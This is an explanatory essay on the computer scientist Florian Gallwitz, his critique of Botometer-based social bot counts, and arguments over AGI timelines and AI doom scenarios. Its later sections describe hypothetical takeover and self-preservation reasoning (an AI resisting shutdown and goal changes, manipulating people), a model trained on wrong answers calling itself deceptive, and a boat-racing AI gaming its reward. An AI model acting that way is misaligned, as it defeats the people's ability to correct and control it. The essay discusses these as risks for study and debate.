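# Florian Gallwitz on AGI, superintelligence and AI timelines

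## Gallwitz's work and where he speaks about AI

Florian Gallwitz is a German computer scientist at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, a university of applied sciences in Nuremberg. Outside his field, he is best known for arguing that few "social bots" (automated accounts that pose as people on social media to influence opinion) actually exist, despite studies that claim to count them. People also credit him with the view that artificial general intelligence is not close, that today's machine learning does not lead to it, and that predictions of an AI catastrophe therefore have little basis.

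Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, if it does. In a doom scenario, advanced AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes one such scenario by former OpenAI employees, in which a superintelligence ends humanity as early as 2030.

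Writers use "AGI" loosely. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions that included human-level intelligence, skill at economically useful thinking, and a new form of life. At Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), one expert complained that the term was becoming vague, and suggested "general purpose" AI for systems that merely handle many different tasks. Two people can therefore agree on everything current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

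### From speech recognition to Nuremberg

Gallwitz's background is in pattern recognition, the engineering field that assigns signals such as speech or images to categories. He worked at the Chair for Pattern Recognition of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, and the German National Library's record of his thesis dates his doctorate there to 2001. The book version, *Integrated Stochastic Models for Spontaneous Speech Recognition* (2002), deals with the filled pauses, slurring, broken-off words, and words outside the system's vocabulary that occur in unrehearsed speech.

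A speech recogniser of that period combined two kinds of model, learned from recordings and text. Hidden Markov models scored how well the sound fitted a candidate word, and a language model scored how probable the sequence of words was. The recogniser then searched for the sequence with the best combined score. Gallwitz, Batliner and colleagues, in *Integrated Recognition of Words and Phrase Boundaries*, added the boundaries between phrases to that search. The word likely to follow "Tuesday" within a phrase differs from the word likely to follow it after the speaker has paused and begun a new phrase, and a model that includes the boundary can treat the two cases separately. Gallwitz, Niemann and colleagues (2002) developed the same idea in a journal article, *Integrated recognition of words and prosodic phrase boundaries*, using the rhythm and melody of speech to find the boundaries.

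So in the 1990s he was building language models that fit the same basic definition as the ones behind ChatGPT, though they were a tiny fraction of the size. The CSAuthors database's *Florian Gallwitz* lists at least 31 publications by him between 1996 and 2022. After the speech work, he published a 2004 article on commercial telephone dialogue systems, then work on drones that follow a person, a walking robot and the detection of faulty solar cells in images. Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz* lists him as a professor of Medieninformatik, or media computing, in Nuremberg.

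### The dispute over social bots

In December 2018 German media reported that social bots had sent 28% of the tweets in the debate over the UN migration pact. The figure came from an unpublished study by Botswatch, a Berlin company that would not name any of the bots it had counted. Gallwitz (2020) later explained his doubts in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement for the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI. He described spotting a bot as a standard pattern recognition problem and passing for a person in conversation as a dialogue system problem. He had worked on both, and neither seemed to him anywhere near solved.

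He worked with Michael Kreil, a data journalist who had criticised the same research at a hacker congress a year earlier. Their main target was Botometer, a tool that most academic studies of the subject relied on. Botometer computes more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, such as its tweet rate and its retweet network, and feeds them to a classifier trained on accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human". The user gets a score from 0 to 5, and studies commonly counted everything above 2.5 as a bot. The labels were poor. Kreil points out that one training set of "verified Twitter bots" came from an older paper about spammers and malware accounts, and that paper had not called them bots.

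Better labels would not have removed the deeper problem, which Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, set out with Bayes' rule. Write x for the features of an account. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible chooses "bot" only when

p(bot) · p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) · p(x | human)

where p(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts. If half of all accounts are bots, it is enough that the features are likelier for a bot than for a human. If the share is 15%, they must be 5.7 times likelier, and if it is 1%, 99 times. Moving the score threshold up or down amounts to choosing a value for p(bot). But p(bot) is the quantity the studies set out to measure, so the researchers' assumption about how many bots there are comes back to them as a finding.

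An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can get. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans. In a sample of 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, it would flag 90 bots and 495 humans, so about 85% of the 585 flagged accounts would be people. A researcher who counted the flags would report a bot share of nearly 6%, when the true share is 1%. If the sample contained no bots, the detector would still flag 500 accounts.

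A standard correction affects how much of the criticism holds. If the error rates are known, one can subtract the false alarms by calculating (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the true 1%. But small errors in the assumed rates can make the estimate badly wrong. If the researcher had believed the false alarm rate was 6% instead of 5%, the formula would have given a negative share of bots. Botometer's false alarm rate varied by much more than that. When Gallwitz and Kreil ran it on members of the US Congress in April 2018, it flagged 47% of them; in May 2019 it flagged 0.4%, possibly because its developers had meanwhile added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That same month it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 60.7% of the genuine bots in one public collection.

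Tests on hand-picked groups cannot show how well the tool works in a real study, so Gallwitz and Kreil also checked real studies. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the roughly 838,000 Twitter followers of seven German parties, or about 83,000 accounts, were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold of 3.8, and it flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 51.8%. To check whether the share of bots had really risen fivefold or the tool was faulty, they sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and reviewed the resulting 109 by hand, looking at timing patterns, posting software, and exchanges with other users. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once, which was apparently enough for a high score.

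For a second check, Gallwitz and Kreil used data from Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines and concluded that bots had little influence. Dunn's team shared its list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Of the 132 accounts Gallwitz and Kreil sampled, 11 no longer existed. Another 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no trace of automation. They included a trauma surgeon, a former director at the World Health Organization and users who had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick Golden Retriever. The remaining five were partly automated but harmless. One passed on job advertisements in Dutch science, and another retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy.

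This is strong evidence that the published counts were wrong, but weaker evidence for Gallwitz's conclusion in his 2020 statement that there were no social bots, at least on Twitter. Finding none in 109 accounts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% among the flagged accounts, or some 7,000 bots among the party followers. The 11 vanished accounts could also have included bots, since Twitter suspends accounts for abusive automation and bots are more likely than human users to have disappeared. The two did not examine the accounts that Botometer had rated human.

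Other researchers have conceded much of this. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on five sets of known bots and known humans and concluded that most studies using it would unknowingly count many people as bots and many bots as people. Klinger, whose own figures were under attack, describes bot identification as tedious and often frustrating work, hampered by poor data access and the lack of standard tools or any reliable ground truth. She defends the field by arguing that the real danger was always the artificial amplification of fringe voices rather than automation, because amplification distorts debate whether a program or a hyperactive human does it.

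Martin Emmer, a communication researcher, told Freie Universität Berlin in an interview that interest groups do use bots but that talk of bots deciding elections is exaggerated. The political scientist Simon Hegelich similarly said, in an interview summarised by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), that people often overestimate the danger and that the harm lies in making some topics look bigger than they are. The stronger claim persisted in TUM's *Social bots* (2022), which described bots so lifelike that non-experts could hardly tell them from people. Gregor Wiedemann found results ranging from bots producing a quarter of all election posts to a whole study without a single bot, according to a summary of his entry on the subject by the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Klinger's point about amplification is fair, but it defends a different research question from the one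 that produced the 83,000 figure.

### What he said about conversational machines

Gallwitz based part of his case against the bots on the limits of AI at the time. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a June 2019 opinion piece for the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, he and Kreil wrote that the chatbots of the day could fail even at making an appointment. They argued that anyone who had built a program that could join political arguments unnoticed would have needed a huge lead over every technology company in the world.

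In a February 2020 statement, Gallwitz wrote that customer service chatbots still took a lot of manual work, because users can enter anything and the possibilities are enormous even on a narrow topic. He added that machine learning hardly helped. He called a sensible political discussion with a chatbot "fernab der Realität" (far from reality). His example was Mitsuku, which had repeatedly won an award as the world's best chatbot. Its programmer had spent 13 years writing 350,000 lines of code, yet it usually revealed that it was a bot at the first question with any depth. A bot for current affairs, he wrote, would need weeks of development for each topic, and by then Twitter users would be discussing something else.

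This was a reasonable account of commercial chatbots in early 2020, and he explicitly tied most of it to the state of the art, but it quickly became outdated. A few months later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Language models can now produce long political arguments in dozens of languages, with irony if asked, without anyone programming the topics by hand. His remark about machine learning held up worst, because machine learning on very large amounts of text is what removed the need for that manual work. Gallwitz had judged the prospects of conversation from long experience of building dialogue systems, but the advance came from scaling up language models, which he also knew well.

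None of this makes the bot counts valid. The accounts that he and Kreil inspected date from before such models were in general use, and one of them belonged to a trauma surgeon with a real name and a hospital post. However, their method of checking is no longer reliable for newer accounts. In 2020 Gallwitz could treat sarcasm, understanding of other users and apt comments on the day's news, taken together, as signs of a human being, but a language model can now produce all of them. His misjudgement does not show that he would be wrong about AGI either, since it is one case of an expert expecting progress to be slower than it was, on a narrower question and over a short period.

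### The public record on AI

Most of what Gallwitz has published about AI's abilities is part of the bot dispute: the 2019 opinion piece, the 2020 statement, the 2022 paper, and his December 2021 talk, *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*. The talk's abstract calls the field's methods "ridiculous, pseudoscientific". He also gave press and radio interviews on bots from December 2018 onwards, and documented his searches on Twitter as he went.

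He later gave a talk titled *Are Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Simply Tools That Replicate Patterns?* at the Pirate Security Conference, a meeting on security policy. The talk is undated, but its title places it after ChatGPT's release. According to the abstract, the talk covers a range of perspectives and recent research on whether such models only reproduce patterns or "can learn and understand the world like humans do". The abstract gives no answer. The organisers failed to record the first ten minutes.

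No dated text in Gallwitz's own words has been found, in German or English, that gives an AI timeline, argues that machine learning cannot reach AGI, or rejects doom scenarios. If he has stated such views, he most likely did so in posts on X (formerly Twitter) or in press interviews. He is on record as distrusting inflated claims about AI and often asking for one concrete example. Both fit the view attributed to him, but many researchers share them and still expect AGI soon. The arguments for the view attributed to him therefore have to come from people who have published them.

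## Whether current machine learning leads to AGI

Gallwitz came closest to addressing this question in his 2020 statement to the German parliament's commission. He wrote that belief in social bots had spread partly because people had unrealistic ideas about "so-called" artificial intelligence and "maßlos überschätzt" (vastly overestimated) how well machines could converse. The same year, TH Nürnberg (2020) announced a public lecture in which Gallwitz would explain the possibilities and limits of current "AI" methods. Both texts concern the technology of the time, not AGI or scaling.

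Sceptics of AGI differ in how much they deny. Ralf Otte, a professor of automation and AI at the TH Ulm, goes furthest. In *Risiko oder Chance?* he holds that no technical system can surpass the human being as a whole, and predicts that even in 50 years no robot will fetch us a coffee at home. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen, said at Science Media Center Germany's August 2025 briefing that AGI might well be possible, but that he saw no way for language models to acquire the logical reasoning it requires. A sceptic could also think that present methods will eventually lead to AGI, and doubt only that they will do so soon.

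Otte's reason is that machine intelligence rests on mathematics and human intelligence does not. Even if that is right, a machine might still do the same intellectual work, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found. The argument is stronger against the older idea of "strong AI", which included consciousness and intentionality (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). AGI in the sense of intellectual work requires neither of these, nor a robot that can carry coffee. The claim about present methods is more interesting because it depends on how those methods work.

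### From word counts to large language models

A speech recogniser of the kind Gallwitz built receives a sound signal X and looks for the word sequence W that is most probable given that signal. By Bayes' rule, P(W|X) equals P(X|W) · P(W) / P(X). The signal is the same for every candidate, so P(X) makes no difference to the ranking, and the recogniser picks

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(X|W) · P(W)

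The hidden Markov models, together called the acoustic model, supply P(X|W). The language model supplies P(W), which engineers traditionally estimated by counting words in a large collection of text.

"Ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same. In an example with invented numbers, the acoustic model gives "I scream" a slightly higher score, 0.003 against 0.002. In a million words of text, "ice" occurs 100 times and "cream" follows it 60 times, while "I" occurs 20,000 times and "scream" follows it twice. The language model therefore gives "ice cream" a probability of 100/1,000,000 × 60/100 = 0.00006, and "I scream" a probability of 20,000/1,000,000 × 2/20,000 = 0.000002. Multiplying these by the acoustic scores gives 0.00000012 for "ice cream" and 0.000000006 for "I scream", so "ice cream" scores 20 times higher.

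This calculation does not represent what ice cream is or why anyone would scream. If "I scream" had never appeared in the text, the phrase's estimated probability would have been zero, and the recogniser could not have chosen it, however clear the recording. Engineers avoid this by reserving a little probability for word pairs missing from the text, but simple versions of the fix do not distinguish sensible unseen pairs from nonsensical ones. Someone who spent years working with such models had good reason to doubt that more counting would produce understanding.

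Large language models have the same basic task as earlier language models. Jens Lehmann, in *Neural Language Models*, describes them as attempts to model the distribution of all possible utterances in a language. Developers often train them on a task as simple as predicting the next word, but at extreme scale and with very large neural networks. The probability of a whole text is still the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

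The main change is in how the model calculates those probabilities. A table of counts can use only the last few words, because longer sequences almost never repeat exactly. A neural network converts words into lists of numbers that it adjusts during training, and words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. After training on many sentences about vets examining cats and dogs, it can give a sensible probability to a vet examining a hamster, even if those words never appeared together. It can also use thousands of preceding words at once.

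Reinforcement learning then changes the goal of training. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, resembling human text no longer raises the score. Tools further extend what the model can do. Software runs the model's output as a command, such as a search or a calculation, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. "It only predicts the next word" still fairly describes how such a system produces its output, but we can infer little from that about which problems the system can solve.

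### The limits that sceptics see

An essay from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, accepts that computing power, data and larger models drove the progress of the past decade. It rejects the conclusion that AGI is now only a matter of resources and investment, because "intelligence is not a statistical phenomenon". On its own, that claim comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. A statistical training method can produce a system that does something other than report statistics, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who do algebra.

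At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, Hoos argued more specifically that showing a computer program is correct requires rules of inference that hold at every step, which a model that produces likely steps does not provide. He said studies had found large problems with the correctness, security and efficiency of code written by language models. By contrast, he said, AI systems built on logic already reason far better than good teams of people in this narrow field, and engineers use them to make sure that the hardware behind models like GPT-5 works. His doubts are therefore about language models in particular, and he also thinks matching human reasoning is too low a target.

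A related claim is that generative AI will keep making errors. Vlek's *The GenAI-bubble will burst, but don’t give up on AI altogether* quotes Michael Biehl, a professor of machine learning, who regards false statements and physically impossible videos as intrinsic to these systems, "not bugs that will disappear with the next version".

Michael Franke, a linguist at Tübingen, gave an example of what current machine learning might be missing. A small language model trained only on sequences of chess moves learned to track the board position and each piece's legal moves, although nobody had programmed the rules. Franke accepted that this was real learning. But he said a human player could learn how an invented piece moves from two or three examples, while the model would need almost complete retraining. He linked this to weaknesses in logical and causal reasoning and in handling unfamiliar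 situations, and expected fixing them to require deep conceptual changes.

Thilo Hagendorff, who researches AI ethics and safety in Stuttgart, was not convinced. Larger models had learned, without anyone planning it, to pick up a rule from a few examples, and he thought they might do so in games too. The chess model is a weak test of this because it was trained only on moves, so nobody could explain a new piece to it in words, as one would to a person.

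Hagendorff's own group trained a language model on wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France, and then asked it about itself. The model described its behaviour as deceptive, though the training examples contained no such descriptions. Hagendorff had also given models psychological tests of whether they can work out what another person knows or falsely believes. About five years earlier, models had failed these tests completely. GPT-3.5 was the first to do fairly well, though small changes to the tests still caused it to make mistakes, and by 2025 models could solve very complicated versions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only repeats its data. They are weaker evidence about AGI as Hoos defines it, the full range of human intelligence including emotional intelligence, because a written test covers only a small part of that range.

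Franke raised another difficulty that such tests do not cover. Using language commits people to things, so if someone promises to come to a barbecue and stays away, the host can ask where they were. Developers know how to collect text, images and video, but they have no comparable record of social life in which the system itself takes part. Franke did not rule out that present methods could lead to AGI, but he thought other approaches might be faster.

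### What a scaling curve predicts

The case for continuing with present methods often begins with a regularity. As developers increase computing power, together with model size and data, a language model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. A common way to write it is

L(C) = L₀ + k · C^(−0.05)

where L is the error, C the computing power used in training, and k a constant. L₀ is the error that would remain for any model, since nobody can predict every next word. The exponent varies between studies, and −0.05 is a typical illustration. Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A hundred times cuts it by 21%. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

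The curve measures average error over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Neither the enormous cost of each improvement, which a sceptic can cite, nor the reliability of the improvements, which an optimist can cite, changes this. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A modest improvement per step can therefore make a model succeed regularly at a task it almost always failed. The average error can also fall because the model has become better at predicting common phrases, with no gain in reasoning.

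Hoos said at the briefing that even the people who train these models usually do not know exactly what they can do. Another DFKI article reports that some researchers doubt that "more data, better results" holds, because they think recent advances have left problems such as common sense unsolved. The scaling curve does not show whether they are right. It covers only the range of computing power that researchers have tried and the prediction task it was fitted to, which leaves out much of what reinforcement learning and tools contribute. We would learn more from testing whether the systems can solve problems unlike those in their training data and whether their abilities keep growing.

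### Problems without a known answer

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the first, because no solution exists for a model to memorise. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result also implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

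This counts heavily against the claim Hoos made in August 2025. Every step of a long proof must hold, and he had seen no way for scaling or incremental improvement ever to give language models the ability to reason like that. He could reply that Lean belongs to the logical tradition he was defending. Franke had suggested such combinations of neural networks and symbolic programs as one possible route to AGI, though he did not expect a breakthrough within two or three years. But the models found the proof on 18 October and the Lean version followed a day later, so Lean seems to have confirmed the reasoning rather than supplied it. Hoos's point about guarantees holds up better, because a language model can produce a convincing but false proof, and here it is the Lean version that rules this out.

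Work on elliptic curves gives the sceptics more support. These are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

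The curves fit a more modest sceptical claim, that current AI is better at extending known methods than at inventing new ones. That would matter for AGI, since the full range of intellectual work includes finding new methods. But one unsolved problem is weak evidence for a general limit, and the local smoothing proof makes it hard to argue that these systems only rearrange what they have seen. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because a computer can check the answers, which gives a clearer training signal than most professional work does.

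### The pace of progress

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on some of that messier work, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent at the time did at least as well as the human professional on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Its older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

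Anyone who thought in 2025 that AI would be unable to do work of this kind for many years was wrong. The result also weakens the argument from intrinsic errors, because even if language models always make some mistakes, these no longer prevent professional-quality work in two projects out of five. Still, the best system fell short in nearly three out of five, and a freelance project with a fixed brief is easier to hand over than a job that requires months of dealing with colleagues. The score may also have risen faster than the underlying ability, as in the example of the 100 steps, because the index gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough.

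The experts at the Science Media Center Germany briefing disagreed about this. They met a week after the release of GPT-5, which had disappointed many people. Franke thought OpenAI was now optimising a product, and he saw no technical advance towards AGI. He also doubted that anyone had much commercial reason to build AGI, since companies could earn plenty by improving what they had. Hagendorff called the disappointment a mood swing and pointed to the trend of the previous three or four years. Progress over the next year supported Hagendorff's view. It also suggests that Franke's distinction between optimising a product and advancing towards AGI matters less than it seemed, because companies that improve their products for coding and office work are extending the range of work those products can do.

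The trend could still end, and Hagendorff gave no mechanism that would keep it going. Many short AI timelines are based on the mechanism of AI speeding up AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one more quickly. In August 2025 he described this as barely observable and still speculative. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's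 leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but the 88% figure is based on code changes rather than hours, so a person who approves a plan in one minute counts as much as one who spends a day rewriting the code.

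The DeepMind figures are much more relevant to when AGI might arrive than to whether present methods can reach it. They are a reason to doubt forecasts that AI research will suddenly accelerate until humans can no longer control its pace. But they give little support to the view that progress will stall, since steady improvement can still be fast.

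## From doubt about AGI to rejecting doom scenarios

Anyone who thinks AGI is far off has an obvious reason not to worry about AI ending humanity. Gallwitz is supposed to reason this way, but without a published text of his on doom scenarios, we cannot tell whether he has other grounds too, such as distrust of the companies that warn of them. The basic argument runs as follows:

1. Doom scenarios require AGI or superintelligence.
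2. Current machine learning does not lead to either.
3. Doom scenarios are therefore no present concern.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because current machine learning could be a dead end while some other method, or a combination of methods, leads to AGI. The argument therefore works only if no other route to AGI will open up soon. Otte can easily assume this because his denial covers every kind of machine, but Hoos doubts only language models and would need a further reason.

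### "Never" and "not soon"

Gallwitz reportedly holds that AGI is not imminent, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible. If AGI is merely distant, the argument rules out doom scenarios only in the near term, and whether to prepare now depends on how long preparation takes. If AGI is 30 years away, and developing reliable methods of control and getting governments to require them takes 10 years, the work can wait for 20. If it takes 25 years, the work has to begin within five.

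Nobody knows how long it will take to develop AGI or to prepare for it, so a sceptic has to think in probabilities. Suppose preparation takes 15 years, and the sceptic sees a 5% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 15% chance within 25. If work starts today, there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives before it is finished. If work starts in ten years, the chance is 15%. Waiting triples the risk of being unprepared, even though the sceptic thinks AGI will probably take more than 25 years. But early work is more likely to be wasted, because researchers have to guess what the eventual systems will be like. Someone preparing for AGI in 2005 would probably not have studied large language models.

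Karl von Wendt is one of the few people who have argued at length in German for preparing early. He completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several AI-related companies and writes science fiction under the name Karl Olsberg. In *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk* (2022), he cited expert estimates of a roughly 25% chance of AGI before 2040 and argued that these odds made it irresponsible to rely on a long timeline. By the time of Heil and von Wendt's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), he himself feared that potentially uncontrollable AI could arrive before 2030, but said that people had to prepare even if he was wrong.

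He also mentioned how quickly such estimates change. In 2022, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years, and a year later he expected it in 5 to 20 years. If a leading researcher's estimate can fall that far in a year, "not soon" is a weak reason to put off work that may take decades. Some of that work also requires rivals to agree. As von Wendt reported in a later post, Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to pause development of the most advanced AI, but that Anthropic cannot pause alone because other developers are less cautious.

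However, the case for preparing could justify drastic action in response to any sufficiently frightening story. Analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability, and if the loss is the whole of humanity, the product is enormous for almost any probability. Von Wendt avoids this problem because he starts from a probability of 25%. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million can ignore his argument. That figure is hard to defend now that AI agents match professionals on two out of five freelance projects, though their success does not show that 25% was right either.

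### Whether loss of control requires AGI

Von Wendt also rejects the first step of the argument. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its influence. He compares this to a game in which people want one outcome, the AI's plan leads to another, and the AI wins if nobody can stop it. To win, it would need to model the world well enough to plan, act by controlling machines or influencing people, and adjust the plan as results came in. It would not need human ability in every field. He told Heil that such a system might be unable to fry an egg and still manipulate people into serving its goal.

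The plan would also have to take account of the system itself, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. This does not involve consciousness or a wish to live. A system that is switched off will usually not achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, so a good plan will tend to include staying switched on. For the same reason, it will tend to include preventing changes to the goal and gaining resources. Von Wendt adds that if the goal leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice that thing to achieve the goal. For example, a system that needs as much computing power as possible might build so many data centres that they heat the planet.

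The philosopher Leonard Dung, quoted in the review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), sets a similar threshold. He thinks dangerous systems would presumably have to surpass people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and be reasonably competent in many others.

This lowers the requirement, though less than it first appears. Von Wendt told Heil that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will never become uncontrollable, and that the danger comes mainly from general systems that can solve almost any problem and make long-term plans. Such a system may fall short of AGI, but it would be most of the way there. A sceptic who doubts that language models will ever reason and plan reliably can still reject the scenario. Other doubts about AGI are weaker grounds for rejecting it. A system might be very bad at learning an invented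 chess piece from two examples, as Franke expects, and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The comparison with games is the weakest part of von Wendt's case. He points out that AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and overtook its predecessor after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero could play an enormous number of games against itself under fixed rules, and losing had no consequences. No AI can practise taking over a society in that way, and a failed attempt would alert people. Its opponents would also include governments and companies with their own AI systems. These differences suggest that "enough skill to win" could be a very high level of skill, though they don't rule out loss of control.

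In 2024 von Wendt said that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. Agents can now plan and carry out whole projects, though mostly projects that people assign them and that have a clear end.

Michael Nielsen thinks the focus on escape is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it will confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. His argument is still about superintelligence, so it does not refute the first step, but some barriers could fall much earlier. Von Wendt himself accepts that people could in theory misuse AlphaFold to develop biological weapons.

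Otte doubts AGI but still sees considerable danger where AI is combined with power, citing a newspaper report on Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. Such cases are not doom scenarios in the sense used here, because people remain in charge. One can therefore consistently reject doom scenarios and still regard AI as very dangerous.

### Weak arguments and commercial motives

Many critics of doom scenarios object that the evidence is poor or that the warnings serve somebody's interests, without relying on a forecast about AGI. The *AI going rogue?* review makes the first objection most systematically. Reinhard Heil, who had interviewed von Wendt two years earlier, co-wrote it.

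In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on existential risk and uncontrollable AI. They found 233 publications. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They examined how the papers defined AI, how they estimated the timing and probability of a loss of control, and which economic and political conditions they considered.

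Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. At that point the papers tended to shift from AI to AGI, which they defined poorly. Numerical forecasts were very common, and one author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise. Almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. The researchers concluded that the scenarios were "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones, rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

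One of the exceptions they discuss is David Thorstad, who disputes that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is as far above humans as humans are above mice. He points to slower growth in hardware performance, falling research productivity and physical limits, and says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is a strong objection to scenarios that depend on an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to von Wendt's, in which self-improvement is expected to follow the initial loss of control but isn't needed for it.

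The review is good evidence that much of the academic literature argues badly, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because people can make many bad arguments for a true conclusion. The complaint about consciousness does not apply to von Wendt or Carlsmith, for instance. The review also left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place, and acknowledges that its databases do not cover every scientific view. Its search ended two years ago, before most of the evidence from AI agents existed.

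The charge of commercial motives is common in the German debate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "we are now in the singularity", the supposed point at which AI begins to outrun human control or understanding. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel notes that OpenAI is among the companies pushing AI forward most aggressively, and warns against turning the singularity into a business. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the AGI story to raise their value. In the 2024 interview, Heil asked von Wendt about the columnist Sascha Lobo's argument that talk of speculative future risks suits AI companies because it distracts from present ones.

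Von Wendt replied that he could understand people who distrusted Altman or Elon Musk, but that more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a warning about extinction in May 2023. He wanted critics to address the scientists' arguments. He is right that a motive does not make a claim false. Motives do matter when a company's word is the main evidence. A company may gain from suggesting that its technology is immensely powerful, but it also gains from assuring customers and regulators that its current products are safe.

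Critics also complain that other AI issues get too little attention. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Between Panic and Acceleration* describes the arrival and workings of AGI as still purely speculative, and complains that nobody asks about technology monopolies and political order. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while highly capable existing models already need urgent governance. They nevertheless take long-term risks seriously.

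That position is sensible and doesn't require anyone to settle whether AGI is coming. Some rules could serve both purposes. Bareis and colleagues describe a proposal by Bajgar and Horenovsky to base AI regulation on rights such as life and security of the person, which would cover self-driving cars as well as any future superintelligence. The conflict is sharper over research money and political time, because devoting them to one problem can leave less for another.

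### Low risk because of limited abilities

Bareis and colleagues want speculation about AI to start from empirical facts. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk* does offer one modest piece of evidence, about an AI trained to play the boat racing game Coast Runners. The AI steered the boat in an endless circle to collect as many bonus points as possible instead of completing the course.

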